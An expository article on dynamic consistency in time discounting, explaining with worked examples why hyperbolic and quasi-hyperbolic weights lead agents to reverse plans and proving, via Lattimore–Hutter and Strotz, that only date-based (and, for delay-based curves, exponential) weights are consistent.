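# Dynamic consistency in time discounting, and why hyperbolic discounting is inconsistent

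## Discount weights, decision dates and reward dates

Time discounting means giving a benefit less weight because it lies in the future. Economists and psychologists use it to describe how people save, diet or put off unpleasant work, and computer scientists use it to set how much later rewards count for artificial agents. A discounting agent ranks its plans by a weighted sum of the rewards they bring. Under some weightings, the agent makes a plan and later abandons it even though it has learned nothing new. An agent that never does this is dynamically consistent, or time-consistent.

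An agent must choose between 100 units of utility on day 10 and 150 units on day 15. It chooses on day 0 but can change its mind as often as it likes until day 10, when it must either take the 100 units or wait five more days for the 150.

Utility here measures how good an outcome is for the agent when it happens, not how much money the agent receives. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, trace the reason for this distinction to a remark by Frank Ramsey in 1928. Someone who can borrow and lend freely at an interest rate r should be equally pleased with £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year, because they can swap one for the other. This holds however impatient they are for pleasures, so their choices between dated payments may reveal the interest rate and little about their own discount weights.

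### The notation

A reward stream is a list of rewards r_0, r_1, r_2 and so on, one for each day. The first option in the example is the stream with r_10 = 100 and zeros everywhere else; the second has r_15 = 150 and zeros everywhere else. An agent deciding on day k gives a stream the value

V_k = Σ w(k, t) × r_t, summed over t = k, k + 1, k + 2, …

and picks the stream with the highest V_k. The sum in this general form comes from the computer scientists Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*. The factor w(k, t) is the discount weight. The philosopher Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, compares it to an exchange rate that converts the currency of the future into that of the present.

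The discount weight is indexed by two dates because an agent may value the same reward differently on different days. The decision date k is the day the agent evaluates its options, and the reward date t is the day the reward arrives. The delay is t − k. In the example, the larger reward always arrives on day 15, so its delay shrinks from 15 days on day 0 to 10 days on day 5 and 5 days on day 10.

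"Distance" is ambiguous here, since it can mean the time from day 0 to the reward or the time from today to the reward. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Strotz (1955) illustrated the difference with a glass of champagne to be drunk next September 26. The weight he gives to drinking it may depend on how far off that day is, or on the fact that it is his birthday. The weight will probably rise as the day approaches if it depends on the time left to wait, but will stay the same if it depends only on the calendar date. Strotz observed that economists commonly overlooked this difference because it has no consequences in a theory that holds the present date fixed.

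Weights that depend only on t − k are delay-based: the agent restarts the same discount curve at each decision. Weights that depend only on t, apart from a common factor that may change with k, are date-based. In *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, Rasmusen (2008) gives the example of planning for his eight-year-old daughter. In 2008, he might discount at 10% a year until 2015 and at 5% from then until 2025, because he expects her to grow more patient. Those weights are date-based. They would be delay-based if, in each of those years, he discounted at 10% for the next seven years and at 5% for the ten after that.

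### Three discount formulas

Exponential discounting uses w(k, t) = γ^(t − k), with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95 per day, each extra day of delay reduces the weight by 5%, whether it is the first day or the hundredth.

Hyperbolic discounting uses w(k, t) = 1/(1 + κ(t − k)), where κ sets how steeply value falls with delay. At κ = 0.2 per day, the first day of waiting reduces the weight by about 17%, and the eleventh reduces the remaining weight by about 6%. In their review *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) credit this formula to the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and James Mazur. George Ainslie had earlier suggested 1 divided by the delay, which is undefined when the delay is zero. Adding 1 to the denominator fixes this by giving an immediate reward a weight of 1.

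Quasi-hyperbolic discounting gives the present, date k, a weight of 1 and each later date t a weight of βδ^(t − k), with β below 1. The weights drop by an extra factor of β between the present and the next date, then fall at a constant rate. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the form in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of later ones. In 1997, Laibson applied it to a single consumer's choices in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*. According to Ericson and Laibson, typical estimates put β well below 1 and δ close to 1. The values of β and δ in the table below are illustrative.

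| Delay in days | Exponential (γ = 0.95) | Hyperbolic (κ = 0.2) | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.6, δ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.774 | 0.500 | 0.571 |
| 10 | 0.599 | 0.333 | 0.543 |
| 15 | 0.463 | 0.250 | 0.516 |

On day 0, the smaller reward is 10 days away and the larger one is 15 days away. The exponential agent values them at 59.9 and 69.5, the hyperbolic agent at 33.3 and 37.5, and the quasi-hyperbolic agent at 54.3 and 77.4. All three plan to wait for the 150, but on day 10 only the exponential agent will still want to wait.

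Hyperbolic discount weights shrink so slowly that they add up to infinity, so a reward of one unit a day for ever would have infinite value. Lattimore and Hutter avoid this by raising the denominator to a power slightly above 1. The problem does not arise when each stream contains a single reward.

### One column for each decision date

To describe an agent's discounting fully, we need a weight for each combination of decision date and reward date. Lattimore and Hutter arrange these weights in a matrix with one column for each decision date. Here is part of the hyperbolic agent's matrix, again with κ = 0.2.

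| Reward date t | Deciding on day 0 | Deciding on day 5 | Deciding on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.500 | 1 | – |
| 10 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.500 |

Each column lists all the weights that affect the agent's choice on one day. Each row shows how the weight on one reward changes as the reward gets closer. The same numbers shift down one row from each column to the next, which is why Lattimore and Hutter call delay-based weights "sliding".

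The dashes stand for rewards already in the past. Any number could go there, because weights on dates before the decision never affect the result, as Lattimore and Hutter (2011) remark in *Time Consistent Discounting*, an earlier version of the same work. Strotz kept past consumption in his sum, partly to allow for a person who enjoys their memories. But past consumption is the same under every plan still open, so it adds the same amount to each.

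Multiplying a whole column by a positive constant changes no choice either. Tripling the day-0 column, for example, raises the weights on days 10 and 15 to 1 and 0.75. The two options are then worth 100 and 112.5 instead of 33.3 and 37.5, and the agent still chooses the larger reward. In general, if one stream has a higher V_k than another, it also has a higher c × V_k for any positive c. Each column can have its own constant because the agent uses only one column at a time.

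So only the ratios between the entries in a column matter. The weight on day 15 doubles from 0.250 to 0.500 between the first column and the last, but that alone isn't evidence that the agent has changed its mind. We also need to know how the weight on day 10 changed.

Lattimore and Hutter write exponential weights as γ^t in every column, while most economists write γ^(t − k) in column k. Dividing column k of the first version by γ^k gives the second. Scaling a column this way doesn't change behaviour, so the two formulas describe the same behaviour.

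An analyst has less freedom to rescale the rewards. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number changes no choices, but stretching the scale unevenly can. If 100 and 150 are replaced by their square roots, 10 and about 12.2, the hyperbolic agent's values on day 0 become 3.33 and 3.06, which reverses the choice. A ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough to define the discounted sum. Strotz likewise notes that in his own version of the model, only linear changes of scale are harmless.

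### Where the model comes from and what it assumes

The model began with this question of scale. Paul Samuelson introduced discounted utility in 1937 in a five-page article, "A Note on Measurement of Utility". In *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, the historian of economics Fievet (2021) argues that Samuelson's aim was the one stated in his title. He wanted to measure utility on a scale where differences are meaningful. To do this, he imagined a person spreading a sum of money over time, supposed that this person maximises total utility discounted at a known constant rate, and used that assumption to work back from the observed spending to the utility function.

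Economists before Samuelson had explained saving and impatience by many motives. In 1834, John Rae listed the wish to leave something to one's heirs, the capacity for self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the excitement of immediate pleasure. Samuelson's model, as Frederick and colleagues put it, compressed all such motives into one number, the discount rate.

Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of this kind (quoted by Fievet), and he denied any connection between this utility and "any welfare concept" (quoted by Callender). He also noticed that his equations, which assumed a constant discount rate, would give the same decisions if the person discounted afresh from each new moment. Eighteen years later, Strotz asked what happens when the rate is not constant.

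The model's most basic assumption is that rewards add up. Two streams with the same discounted total are equally good, even if one is steady and the other swings between very low and very high rewards. In its usual economic form, the model also assumes that what a person consumes on one day doesn't affect how much they benefit from consumption on another. Frederick and colleagues point out that this is odd, because it implies that whether someone prefers Italian or Thai food tonight doesn't depend on what they ate last night. Lattimore and Hutter keep the first assumption but drop the second, letting each reward depend on the whole history of actions, so that a second pizza in a row can bring less than the first.

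The same set of weights must apply to every kind of reward. Frederick and colleagues note that if people discounted fruit faster than holidays, we would need to speak of "banana time preference" and "vacation time preference". Strotz also leaves out risk. In the running example, both rewards are certain, the agent knows their sizes from the start, and no news arrives between day 0 and day 10.

Frederick and colleagues warn that a constant discount rate ensures consistency only if the agent uses the same curve at every decision date. Suppose an agent discounts exponentially at γ = 0.95 on day 0 but, for no reason it could have foreseen, at γ = 0.90 on day 10. On day 0 it plans to wait for the 150. On day 10 that reward is worth 150 × 0.90^5, or about 88.6, and the agent takes the 100. The agent is inconsistent even though each column is exponential, so "exponential discounting" here always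 means one γ for all decision dates.

Real agents may well change their weights with age. Lattimore and Hutter mention that children plan a few months or at most years ahead, while adults also think of retirement. Unlike Samuelson's single curve, w(k, t) can represent this change because it depends on both dates.

### Dynamic consistency in words

An agent is dynamically consistent if a plan that is best at one decision date remains best at every later one, unless the agent gets new information. In the example, an agent that plans on day 0 to wait for the 150 must still prefer to wait when day 10 arrives and it can take the 100 immediately.

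Because of the proviso about information, ordinary changes of plan don't count as inconsistent. A runner who plans on Monday to train on Friday, but stays home because of a twisted ankle, has not been inconsistent. Ericson and Laibson handle such cases by comparing preferences separately for each circumstance. Here, they would compare the runner's preference on Monday for a Friday with a twisted ankle to the runner's preference when that Friday comes.

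Dynamic consistency is easy to confuse with stationarity and time invariance, which Halevy's *Time Consistency* (2015) defines separately. Preferences are stationary if, for a fixed decision date, moving both rewards by the same number of days doesn't change which one the agent prefers. If the agent prefers 150 on day 15 to 100 on day 10 when deciding on day 0, it also prefers 150 on day 5 to 100 immediately. Preferences are time invariant if moving the decision date and both rewards together doesn't change the choice, so an agent offered 100 now or 150 in five days chooses the same on day 10 as it would have on day 0. Preferences are dynamically consistent if moving only the decision date, while the rewards stay on their calendar dates, doesn't change the choice.

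Suppose an experimenter asks people on day 0 to choose between 100 now and 150 in five days, and also between 100 in ten days and 150 in fifteen days. This tests stationarity but not dynamic consistency, because people make both choices on the same day and have no chance to go back on a plan.

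## The condition for dynamic consistency

Testing whether an agent is dynamically consistent requires comparing the plans it makes on different days. Lattimore and Hutter formalize this comparison in a definition that covers agents who act many times and whose rewards may depend on chance.

Their definition concerns policies. A policy assigns an action to every history, which is a full record of the agent's actions, observations and rewards so far. For each action, an environment determines the reward that follows and the probability of each observation. In a given environment, the optimal policies for decision date k are those with the highest expected V_k, and there can be several because of ties.

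The weights w(k, t) are dynamically consistent if, in every environment and for any two decision dates j and k, the same policies are optimal for j and for k. The comparison covers only actions that still lie ahead on both dates. The 2011 version by Lattimore and Hutter makes this explicit by comparing policies only after histories that reach at least as far as both dates.

The words "in every environment" are needed because an agent with inconsistent weights can follow its plan in some environments. If the larger reward in the running example were 250 instead of 150, the hyperbolic agent would value the two options at 33.3 and 62.5 on day 0, and at 100 and 125 on day 10, so it would wait for the larger reward as planned. Its weights are still inconsistent because other choices would make it change its plan.

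Simulations can fail to show inconsistency for the same reason. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) simulated a hyperbolic agent that chose repeatedly between a small immediate reward and a large one several steps away. The agent departed from its plan at only one of the eleven values of κ they tried, although they checked each action only against the plan from one step earlier.

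### The theorem and its proof

Lattimore and Hutter's main theorem replaces this search through all environments with a check on the weights themselves. The weights are consistent exactly when, for each decision date k, there is a positive number a(k) such that

w(k, t) = a(k) × w(0, t) for every t from k onward.

In the matrix of weights, the day-k column must be a multiple of the day-0 column from row k down. For the exponential agent with γ = 0.95, the weights on days 10 and 15 are 0.599 and 0.463 in the day-0 column, and 1 and 0.774 in the day-10 column. Multiplying the first pair by 1.67 gives the second. For the hyperbolic agent, the pairs are 0.333 and 0.250, then 1 and 0.500. The weight on day 10 triples but the weight on day 15 only doubles, so no single multiplier turns the first pair into the second.

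One direction of the proof is short. Suppose the numbers a(k) exist. On day k, the agent ranks its options by

V_k = Σ w(k, t) × r_t = a(k) × Σ w(0, t) × r_t, summed over t = k, k + 1, k + 2, …

The last sum is the part of V_0 that the agent can still affect on day k. Since a(k) is positive, the agent ranks the remaining options as it did on day 0. If another course of action were better on day k, switching to it would also have raised V_0, so the original plan would not have been the best. When chance is involved, the same argument holds with expected rewards in place of r_t.

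The number a(k) has to be positive. If it were zero, the agent would be indifferent between all its options on day k, and if it were negative, the agent would rank them in reverse.

The other direction takes more work to prove, because it requires showing that any other weights lead to a change of plan in some environment. Lattimore and Hutter use a choice between an earlier reward and a later one, like the choice in the running example.

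Consistency first requires the day-0 and day-k weights to be zero on the same days from day k onward. Suppose instead that w(0, t) is positive but w(k, t) is zero for some t from k onward, and that the agent can choose between a reward of 1 on day t and nothing at all. By the day-k weights both options are optimal, but by the day-0 weights only the reward is. The optimal policies differ, so the weights are inconsistent. The same argument works with days 0 and k swapped.

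Now suppose the zeros match, but no positive a(k) works for some k. At least one date from k onward must have a positive weight, because if all the weights were zero any a(k) would do. Call the earliest such date t1, and try a = w(k, t1)/w(0, t1). This value must fail at some later date t2, which means that

w(k, t2)/w(k, t1) ≠ w(0, t2)/w(0, t1).

Let r be the number halfway between these two ratios, and offer the agent r on day t1 or 1 on day t2. With the day-k weights, the agent prefers the later reward if w(k, t2) is greater than r × w(k, t1), or in other words if the ratio on the left is greater than r. With the day-0 weights, it prefers the later reward if the ratio on the right is greater than r. One ratio is above r and the other is below it, so the agent prefers to wait on one of the two dates but not on the other. The weights are therefore inconsistent, which completes the proof.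 (The last lines of Lattimore and Hutter's preprint swap the two agents' preferences, but this slip doesn't affect the argument.)

The running example uses this construction. For the hyperbolic agent, the ratio of the weight on day 15 to the weight on day 10 is 0.75 when evaluated on day 0 and 0.5 when evaluated on day 10. The ratio of the smaller reward to the larger, 100/150 or about 0.67, lies between these two values.

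The 2011 proof instead uses two rewards between which the agent is indifferent on day 0. For the hyperbolic agent, these could be 75 on day 10 and 100 on day 15, since both are worth 25 on day 0. If the weights are consistent, both options must still be optimal on day k, so the agent must still be indifferent. That is possible only if the ratio of the two weights has stayed the same. The hyperbolic agent fails this condition, because on day 10 it values the rewards at 75 and 50.

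### The ratio test

The proof suggests a simpler test for consistency. The ratio of the weights on any two reward dates must be the same on every decision date up to the earlier reward date. In Strotz's example, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 should be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

Checking neighbouring dates is enough, because the ratio for any longer interval is a product of one-day ratios. So the weights are consistent if w(k, t + 1)/w(k, t) depends on t but not on k. Where a zero weight makes a ratio undefined, the zeros must fall on the same dates in every column.

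The condition can also be factorised as w(k, t) = a(k) × b(t) for all t from k onward, where a depends only on the decision date and b only on the reward date. This form follows from the theorem with b(t) = w(0, t). Weights of this form are the date-based weights of the previous section, so the theorem means that weights are consistent exactly when they are date-based.

Any list of non-negative numbers b(0), b(1), b(2) and so on, one for each calendar date, gives consistent weights if the agent uses the same list on every decision date. According to Lattimore and Hutter, every consistent set of weights arises this way, apart from scaling. The numbers need not fall smoothly, or at all. For example, an agent that gives no weight to anything that happens on a Tuesday is consistent, provided it ignores the same Tuesdays on every decision date.

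Rasmusen compares changing discount rates to the interest rates on bonds. Long-term and short-term interest rates usually differ, and economists assume a single constant rate only to simplify their models. Discount rates that vary from year to year likewise don't cause dynamic inconsistency, as long as the agent doesn't revise the rate for a given year as that year approaches.

### Distance from a fixed date and distance from today

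Under the theorem, dynamic consistency requires a reward's weight to depend on its distance from day 0 and not on the decision date, apart from the harmless factor a(k). Distance from today is t − k, which changes with the decision date. Strotz proved that weights based on this distance meet the condition only if the discount curve is exponential.

In his introduction, Strotz calls it crucial that people discount a future pleasure by how far off it is, whatever its calendar date. This assumption creates the inconsistency he wants to study, but it is easy to misread as a way to avoid inconsistency.

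Adding a second date to his champagne example shows the difference. Suppose he can drink the glass on his birthday, September 26, or a day later with a friend, which would make it 10% more enjoyable. If his weights depend on the date and his birthday gets 1.5 times the weight of the following day, he plans in June to drink it on his birthday, and he still wants to when September 26 comes.

Suppose instead that he discounts hyperbolically by delay, with κ = 0.2 per day, and that the birthday has no special weight. On June 18, a hundred days ahead, the weights on the two dates are 1/21 and 1/21.2, which differ by less than 1%, so he plans to wait for his friend. On September 26 the weights are 1 and 0.83. The glass with his friend is now worth 1.1 × 0.83, or about 0.92 of a glass today, so he drinks alone.

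He changes his mind because the weight on September 26 has risen 21-fold since June, while the weight on September 27 has risen only about 18-fold.

Rasmusen calls the two kinds of time "absolute" and "relativistic". He also uses "exponential discounting" for any date-based weights, even when the rate varies from year to year. His claim that every form of discounting except the exponential is inconsistent is therefore close to Lattimore and Hutter's theorem rather than Strotz's narrower result. He adds that one generally can't tell which kind of time an agent uses from its discount curve on a single day. Telling them apart requires at least two columns of the matrix.

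Recent work on artificial agents uses both conventions, which can make true statements look contradictory. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) includes a proposition that a discount function is temporally consistent only if it is exponential, which is correct when the weights are attached to delays. In *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), a "time-consistent discount sequence" is any list of non-negative weights with a finite sum, which is also correct because each weight belongs to a date. On each day, the agent divides the weights by the sum of those that remain, and this sets a(k).

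Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, likewise start from a list of weights counted from time 0. On day k they divide the remaining weights by that day's weight, so that an immediate reward always has a weight of 1. They point out that in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards how to act, the agent needs to know the date unless the weights are exponential. The best action in the same situation can differ between day 0 and day 50, because the weights may fall more slowly from day 50 onward. They say that an earlier hyperbolic method by Fedus and colleagues (2019) was inconsistent because it used one rule for all dates.

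### Applying the test

The table applies the ratio test to five common kinds of weights. The verdicts are Lattimore and Hutter's.

| Weights | w(k, t) | Ratio w(k, t + 1)/w(k, t) | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime, ending on day m | 1 if t < m, otherwise 0 | 1 until day m − 1, then 0 | Yes |
| Moving horizon of H steps | 1 if t − k < H, otherwise 0 | 1 until day k + H − 1, then 0 | No |
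| No discounting | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Exponential | γ^(t − k) | γ | Yes |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | (1 + κ(t − k))/(1 + κ(t + 1 − k)) | No |

A fixed lifetime and a moving horizon are the same on day 0 if m = H. They differ from day 1, when the moving horizon extends to include one more day. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) uses a fixed lifetime to keep its agents consistent.

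An inconsistent agent can become more patient over time. If the agent in the running example has a moving horizon of 12 days, then on day 0 it gives no weight to the 150 on day 15, so it plans to take the 100 on day 10. By day 4 the 150 is within the horizon, and the agent decides to wait for it. The agent has learned nothing new, because it knew about both rewards from the start.

Quasi-hyperbolic weights also fail the test. For two neighbouring dates, the ratio of the later weight to the earlier one is δ while both dates are in the future, but drops to βδ when the earlier date becomes the present. Lattimore and Hutter also list power discounting as consistent. Its weights, t^(−k) for some k above 1, depend only on the date t.

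### When discounting and utility do not separate

So far, the agent has multiplied each reward by a weight, and the size of the reward has not depended on when the agent decides. Drouhin (2017), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, drops this assumption. Time is continuous, and his consumer chooses how much to consume at every moment up to a known final date. The consumer has capital that earns interest at a constant rate.

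Let v(c, t, k) be the felicity, or momentary benefit, that the consumer assigns at decision date k to consuming an amount c at date t. This single function includes both discounting and taste. The consumer is consistent if, for every interest rate and every initial capital, the path of consumption planned at one date is still the best path at every later date. Drouhin proves that this happens exactly when

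v(c, t, k) = a(k) × u(c, t) + g(t, k).

So felicity must separate into a factor for the decision date and a factor for the consumption date. The extra term g doesn't depend on consumption, so it doesn't affect choices. If felicity is a discount weight times an unchanging utility, the condition reduces to w(k, t) = a(k) × b(t). Drouhin credits this case to Burness's *A Note on Consistent Naive Intertemporal Decision Making* (1976).

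The proof uses the slope of the planned consumption path, which equals (i − Θ)/ρ, where i is the interest rate. Θ is the rate at which the benefit of a little extra consumption falls as its date moves later, and ρ is the rate at which that benefit falls as consumption rises. A consistent consumer plans the same slope on every decision date k, whatever the interest rate. The slope is −Θ/ρ when the interest rate is zero and rises by 1/ρ for each unit of interest, so neither −Θ/ρ nor 1/ρ can depend on k. Therefore neither Θ nor ρ can depend on k, so the relative benefit of extra consumption at any two dates is the same on every decision date, as in the ratio test.

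Drouhin's condition allows both tastes and discount rates to change. A consumer may expect to be more impatient at 70 than at 40, or to mind ups and downs in consumption more, and still be consistent. They become inconsistent if their preferences at 60 about consumption at 70 differ from those they had at 40.

### Weights that are nearly consistent

A computer rounds its numbers, so even an exponential agent may have weights that fail the test slightly. Lattimore and Hutter prove that small failures do little harm. They measure the harm as regret, which is the day-0 value of the agent's original plan minus the day-0 value of what it does when it replans every day.

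They measure the failure by comparing neighbouring columns. Let Δ(k) be the sum of the absolute differences between w(k, t) and w(k + 1, t), over all dates t from k + 1 onward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that from some day T onward, all future rewards together are worth at most ε on day 0, whatever the agent does. Then

regret ≤ ε + Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T − 1).

The bound follows from adding up the effects of the daily changes in the weights. When the agent replaces its day-k weights with its day-(k + 1) weights, the difference in value between any two plans changes by at most Δ(k), because the rewards on any one day can't differ by more than 1. So each new plan can be worth at most Δ(k) less than the old one by the day-k weights. The agent's actions from day T onward can reduce the value by at most a further ε. The 2011 version of the theorem also had a term for the difference between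 the first column and a later one, which the later version removes.

Rescaling the columns changes the bound but not the agent's behaviour. With exponential weights γ^t, all the columns are identical from row k down, so each Δ(k) is 0. With γ^(t − k), each Δ(k) is 1, and the bound is useless even though the agent never changes its plan. It therefore makes sense to rescale the columns to be as similar as possible before applying the theorem.

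Lattimore and Hutter apply the result to an agent whose limited computing power lets it look only N steps ahead. Its weights would be consistent without this limit, but they stop after N steps. Each new column differs from the previous one only in the entry for the day that has just come within the agent's horizon. The regret is therefore at most about the sum of the original weights over the N days beyond the first horizon.

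For exponential weights with γ = 0.95 and N = 100, that sum is about 0.12, while the greatest possible value on day 0 is 19.9. With N = 10, the bound is 4.8 out of a possible 8.0, a much weaker guarantee. A moving horizon is inconsistent in both cases, but the inconsistency has little effect when the horizon is long and the underlying weights fall quickly.

The bound can't be much improved in general. Lattimore and Hutter construct weights and an environment for which the regret nearly equals it.

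### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment, including the probabilities of chance events. A policy specifies a response to every possible observation, so an agent that planned to take an umbrella if it rained isn't changing its policy when it rains and it takes one. But the theorem doesn't apply if the agent learns that its probabilities were wrong, or that a reward is not the size it expected.

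Drouhin leaves out uncertainty. In models with random shocks, even a fully rational consumer revises their spending as news arrives, so a change of plan is no longer a sign of inconsistency.

The theorem also assumes that the agent maximises a discounted sum, or its expected value. The factor a(k) then does not affect the agent's choices, because multiplying every total by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. Moghimi and colleagues note that some measures of risk lack this property. One is entropic risk, which scores an uncertain total G as −(1/λ) × log E[e^(−λG)], where E is the expected value and λ sets the degree of caution.

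An agent that discounts exponentially can reverse its choices if it uses entropic risk. Take λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, and let the agent choose between a certain reward of 10 on day 45 and a coin toss on the same day that pays 40 or nothing. On day 0, the discount weight on day 45 is about 0.1, so the agent compares a certain 1 with an even chance of 4 or nothing. The coin toss scores 1.13, so the agent plans to take it. On day 45, the weight is 1 and the coin toss scores 1.39 against a certain 10, so the agent takes the certain reward.

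The weights in this example pass the ratio test, but the agent still abandons its plan. Moghimi and colleagues avoid the problem by having the agent keep a running total of its past rewards and judge every later choice by the score that choice would have had at time 0.

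## Why only exponential discounting passes when delay alone counts

A date-based agent can give calendar dates any weights and still be consistent. A delay-based agent uses the same curve f at every decision, giving a reward at time t the weight f(t − k) when it decides at time k. It is consistent only if f is exponential, because otherwise the columns of its matrix are not multiples of one another. Strotz proved this for a consumer who spreads a stock of goods over time. A shorter proof follows from the general condition for consistency.

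### Strotz's consumer

The consumer starts with a fixed stock, which earns no interest, and decides how much of it to consume at each moment until a final date T. Time is continuous. At decision date k, the consumer wants to maximise

∫ f(t − k) × u(C(t), t) dt, taken from 0 to T,

where C(t) is consumption at date t and u is the utility it brings. (Strotz writes λ for the curve f and τ for the decision date.) An immediate benefit has weight 1, so f(0) = 1.

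Let m(t) be the marginal utility at date t, meaning the extra utility from consuming slightly more then. In the best plan made at date 0, the discounted marginal utility f(t) × m(t) must be the same at every date. If it were higher at one date than at another, the consumer could do better by moving some consumption to the date where it was higher. Since f(t) × m(t) is constant, m must rise in proportion as fast as f falls:

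−f′(t)/f(t) = m′(t)/m(t).

At a later date k, the consumer can plan again with whatever is left of the stock. The same reasoning now gives

−f′(t − k)/f(t − k) = m′(t)/m(t).

If the old plan is still the best, m(t) is the same function in both equations, so the left-hand sides must be equal. Therefore f must fall at the same proportional rate at delay t as at delay t − k, for every k up to t. Setting k = t shows that the rate at any delay equals the rate at delay zero. A curve that falls at a constant proportional rate is exponential, f(t) = γ^t. Strotz calls this "the harmony case".

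The hyperbolic curve falls at the rate κ/(1 + κ × delay). With κ = 0.2, this rate drops from 0.2 a day at first to 0.067 a day at a delay of ten days. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, marginal utility is 1/C, and the consumer's best plan makes consumption proportional to the discount weights. On day 0, the hyperbolic consumer plans to consume four units on day 10 for every three on day 15. On day 10, the consumer changes the plan to two units that day for every one on day 15. An exponential consumer with γ = 0.95 plans about 77 units on day 15 for every 100 on day 10, and keeps that plan when day 10 comes.

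Strotz shows that the result also holds when u includes many goods, past consumption or the speed at which consumption changes, and when the constraints are arbitrarily complicated. But the decision date may affect u and the constraints only by fixing past choices. The old and new weights must then be positive multiples of each other, which again makes f exponential.

None of this is a reason to expect people to discount exponentially. The economist Arthur Pigou had compared impatience to a defect in the telescope through which we look at the future. Strotz saw no reason why the defect should take exactly an exponential form.

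### A shorter derivation

The general condition for consistency requires a positive number a(k) for each decision date. For delay-based weights, it becomes

f(t − k) = a(k) × f(t) for every t from k onward.

At t = k, the left-hand side is f(0) = 1, so a(k) = 1/f(k). Putting this back into the condition, and writing s for the delay t − k, gives

f(s + k) = f(s) × f(k).

So a wait of fifteen days must reduce a reward's weight by the same factor as a wait of ten days followed by a wait of five. Suppose time comes in whole days, and let γ = f(1). Then f(2) = f(1) × f(1) = γ², f(3) = f(2) × f(1) = γ³, and in general f(n) = γ^n. Lattimore and Hutter get the result in much the same way, by comparing the first two columns of the matrix.

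The derivation doesn't assume that the weights fall with delay. If γ = 1, the agent doesn't discount, and if γ is above 1, it cares more about later rewards. Both kinds of agent are consistent whenever their sums are finite. Restricting γ to values below 1 requires a separate assumption that the agent is impatient.

The equation can also quickly rule out a curve. For the hyperbolic agent with κ = 0.2, f(5) is 0.5, so f(10) would have to be 0.25 to satisfy the equation, but it is 0.333.

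In continuous time, delays can also be fractions of a day. Since f(½) × f(½) = f(1), the weight at half a day is the square root of γ, and similar reasoning gives f(s) = γ^s for every fraction s. Extending this formula to irrational delays, such as √2 days, requires a further assumption. Without one, the equation has other solutions, which are unbounded on every interval.

It is enough to assume that f is continuous at a single point, or that it never rises. If f never rises, the weight at √2 days lies between the weights at fractions just below and just above √2, and those weights approach γ^√2 as the fractions approach √2. If an agent never gives a delayed reward more weight than an immediate one, f never rises, because f(k) is at most 1 and so f(s + k) = f(s) × f(k) is at most f(s). Strotz assumed piecewise differentiability, which is more than the theorem needs.

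### The running example

For the agent with γ = 0.95, the ratio of the weight on day 15 to the weight on day 10 is

0.95^(15 − k)/0.95^(10 − k) = 0.95^5, or about 0.774.

The decision date k cancels out of this ratio. The agent waits for the 150 if the ratio is above 100/150, or about 0.667. The ratio is above that threshold, so the agent waits on every decision date. It values the two rewards at 77.4 and 89.8 on day 5, and at 100 and 116.1 on day 10. Both values grow as the rewards approach, but the larger reward is always worth about 16% more than the smaller one.

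A less patient exponential agent would choose differently but be just as consistent. If γ is below about 0.922, then γ^5 is below 0.667, so the agent plans from the start to take the 100 and does so on day 10.

### Calendar dates in Strotz's model

The utility function u(C(t), t) depends on the date t as well as the amount consumed. Strotz included the date so that a glass of champagne could bring more utility on his birthday. His theorem therefore restricts only f, the part of the weight that depends on delay.

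Suppose the calendar enters as a simple multiplier b(t), which is high on birthdays, for example. The total weight on date t is then f(t − k) × b(t). Consistency requires f to be exponential, so the total weight is

γ^(t − k) × b(t) = γ^(−k) × [γ^t × b(t)].

The factor γ^(−k) is the same for all reward dates, so it changes no choices. The part in square brackets can be any list of positive numbers, because b(t) can be anything. To produce a particular list B(t), we can pick any γ and set b(t) = B(t)/γ^t. Since any γ can give the same total weights, we can't learn anything about how the agent discounts from the exponential curve in the formula. Drouhin calls the curve a "mathematical artefact".

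One of Drouhin's examples is a person who enjoys consumption more in summer than in winter. On decision date k, the weight on consumption at date t is (δ + cos k)/(δ + cos t), where δ is above 1 and the cosine completes one cycle a year, starting at midwinter. If δ = 3, consumption at midsummer counts for twice as much as consumption at midwinter, on every decision date. No curve based on delay alone could produce these weights, because a half-year delay gets a weight of 2 when the decision is made at midwinter and ½ when it is made at midsummer. The person is still consistent, and fits into Strotz's model once b(t) includes the seasons.

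### Stationarity, time invariance and consistency

Writing Halevy's three properties in symbols shows exactly what the theorem assumes. Take two rewards, x and y, and let P(k; s, t) be the agent's preference on day k between x on day s and y on day t. The agent may prefer x, prefer y or be indifferent. For all rewards, and for all dates that put neither reward before the decision date:

- Stationarity (only the rewards move): P(k; s, t) = P(k; s + d, t + d).
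- Time invariance (everything moves): P(k; s, t) = P(k + d; s + d, t + d).
- Dynamic consistency (only the decision date moves): P(k; s, t) = P(k + d; s, t).

Halevy states the definitions for indifference only and notes that they extend to strict preferences if the agent prefers more money to less and getting it sooner to getting it later.

Any two of the properties imply the third, because we can make any of these moves by combining the other two. Stationarity and time invariance imply consistency:

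P(k; s, t) = P(k; s − d, t − d) = P(k + d; s, t).

The first step moves both rewards d days earlier, which stationarity allows, and the second moves everything d days later, which time invariance allows. Stationarity and consistency imply time invariance:

P(k; s, t) = P(k; s + d, t + d) = P(k + d; s + d, t + d).

Here the rewards move first and the decision date follows. Time invariance and consistency imply stationarity:

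P(k; s, t) = P(k + d; s + d, t + d) = P(k; s + d, t + d).

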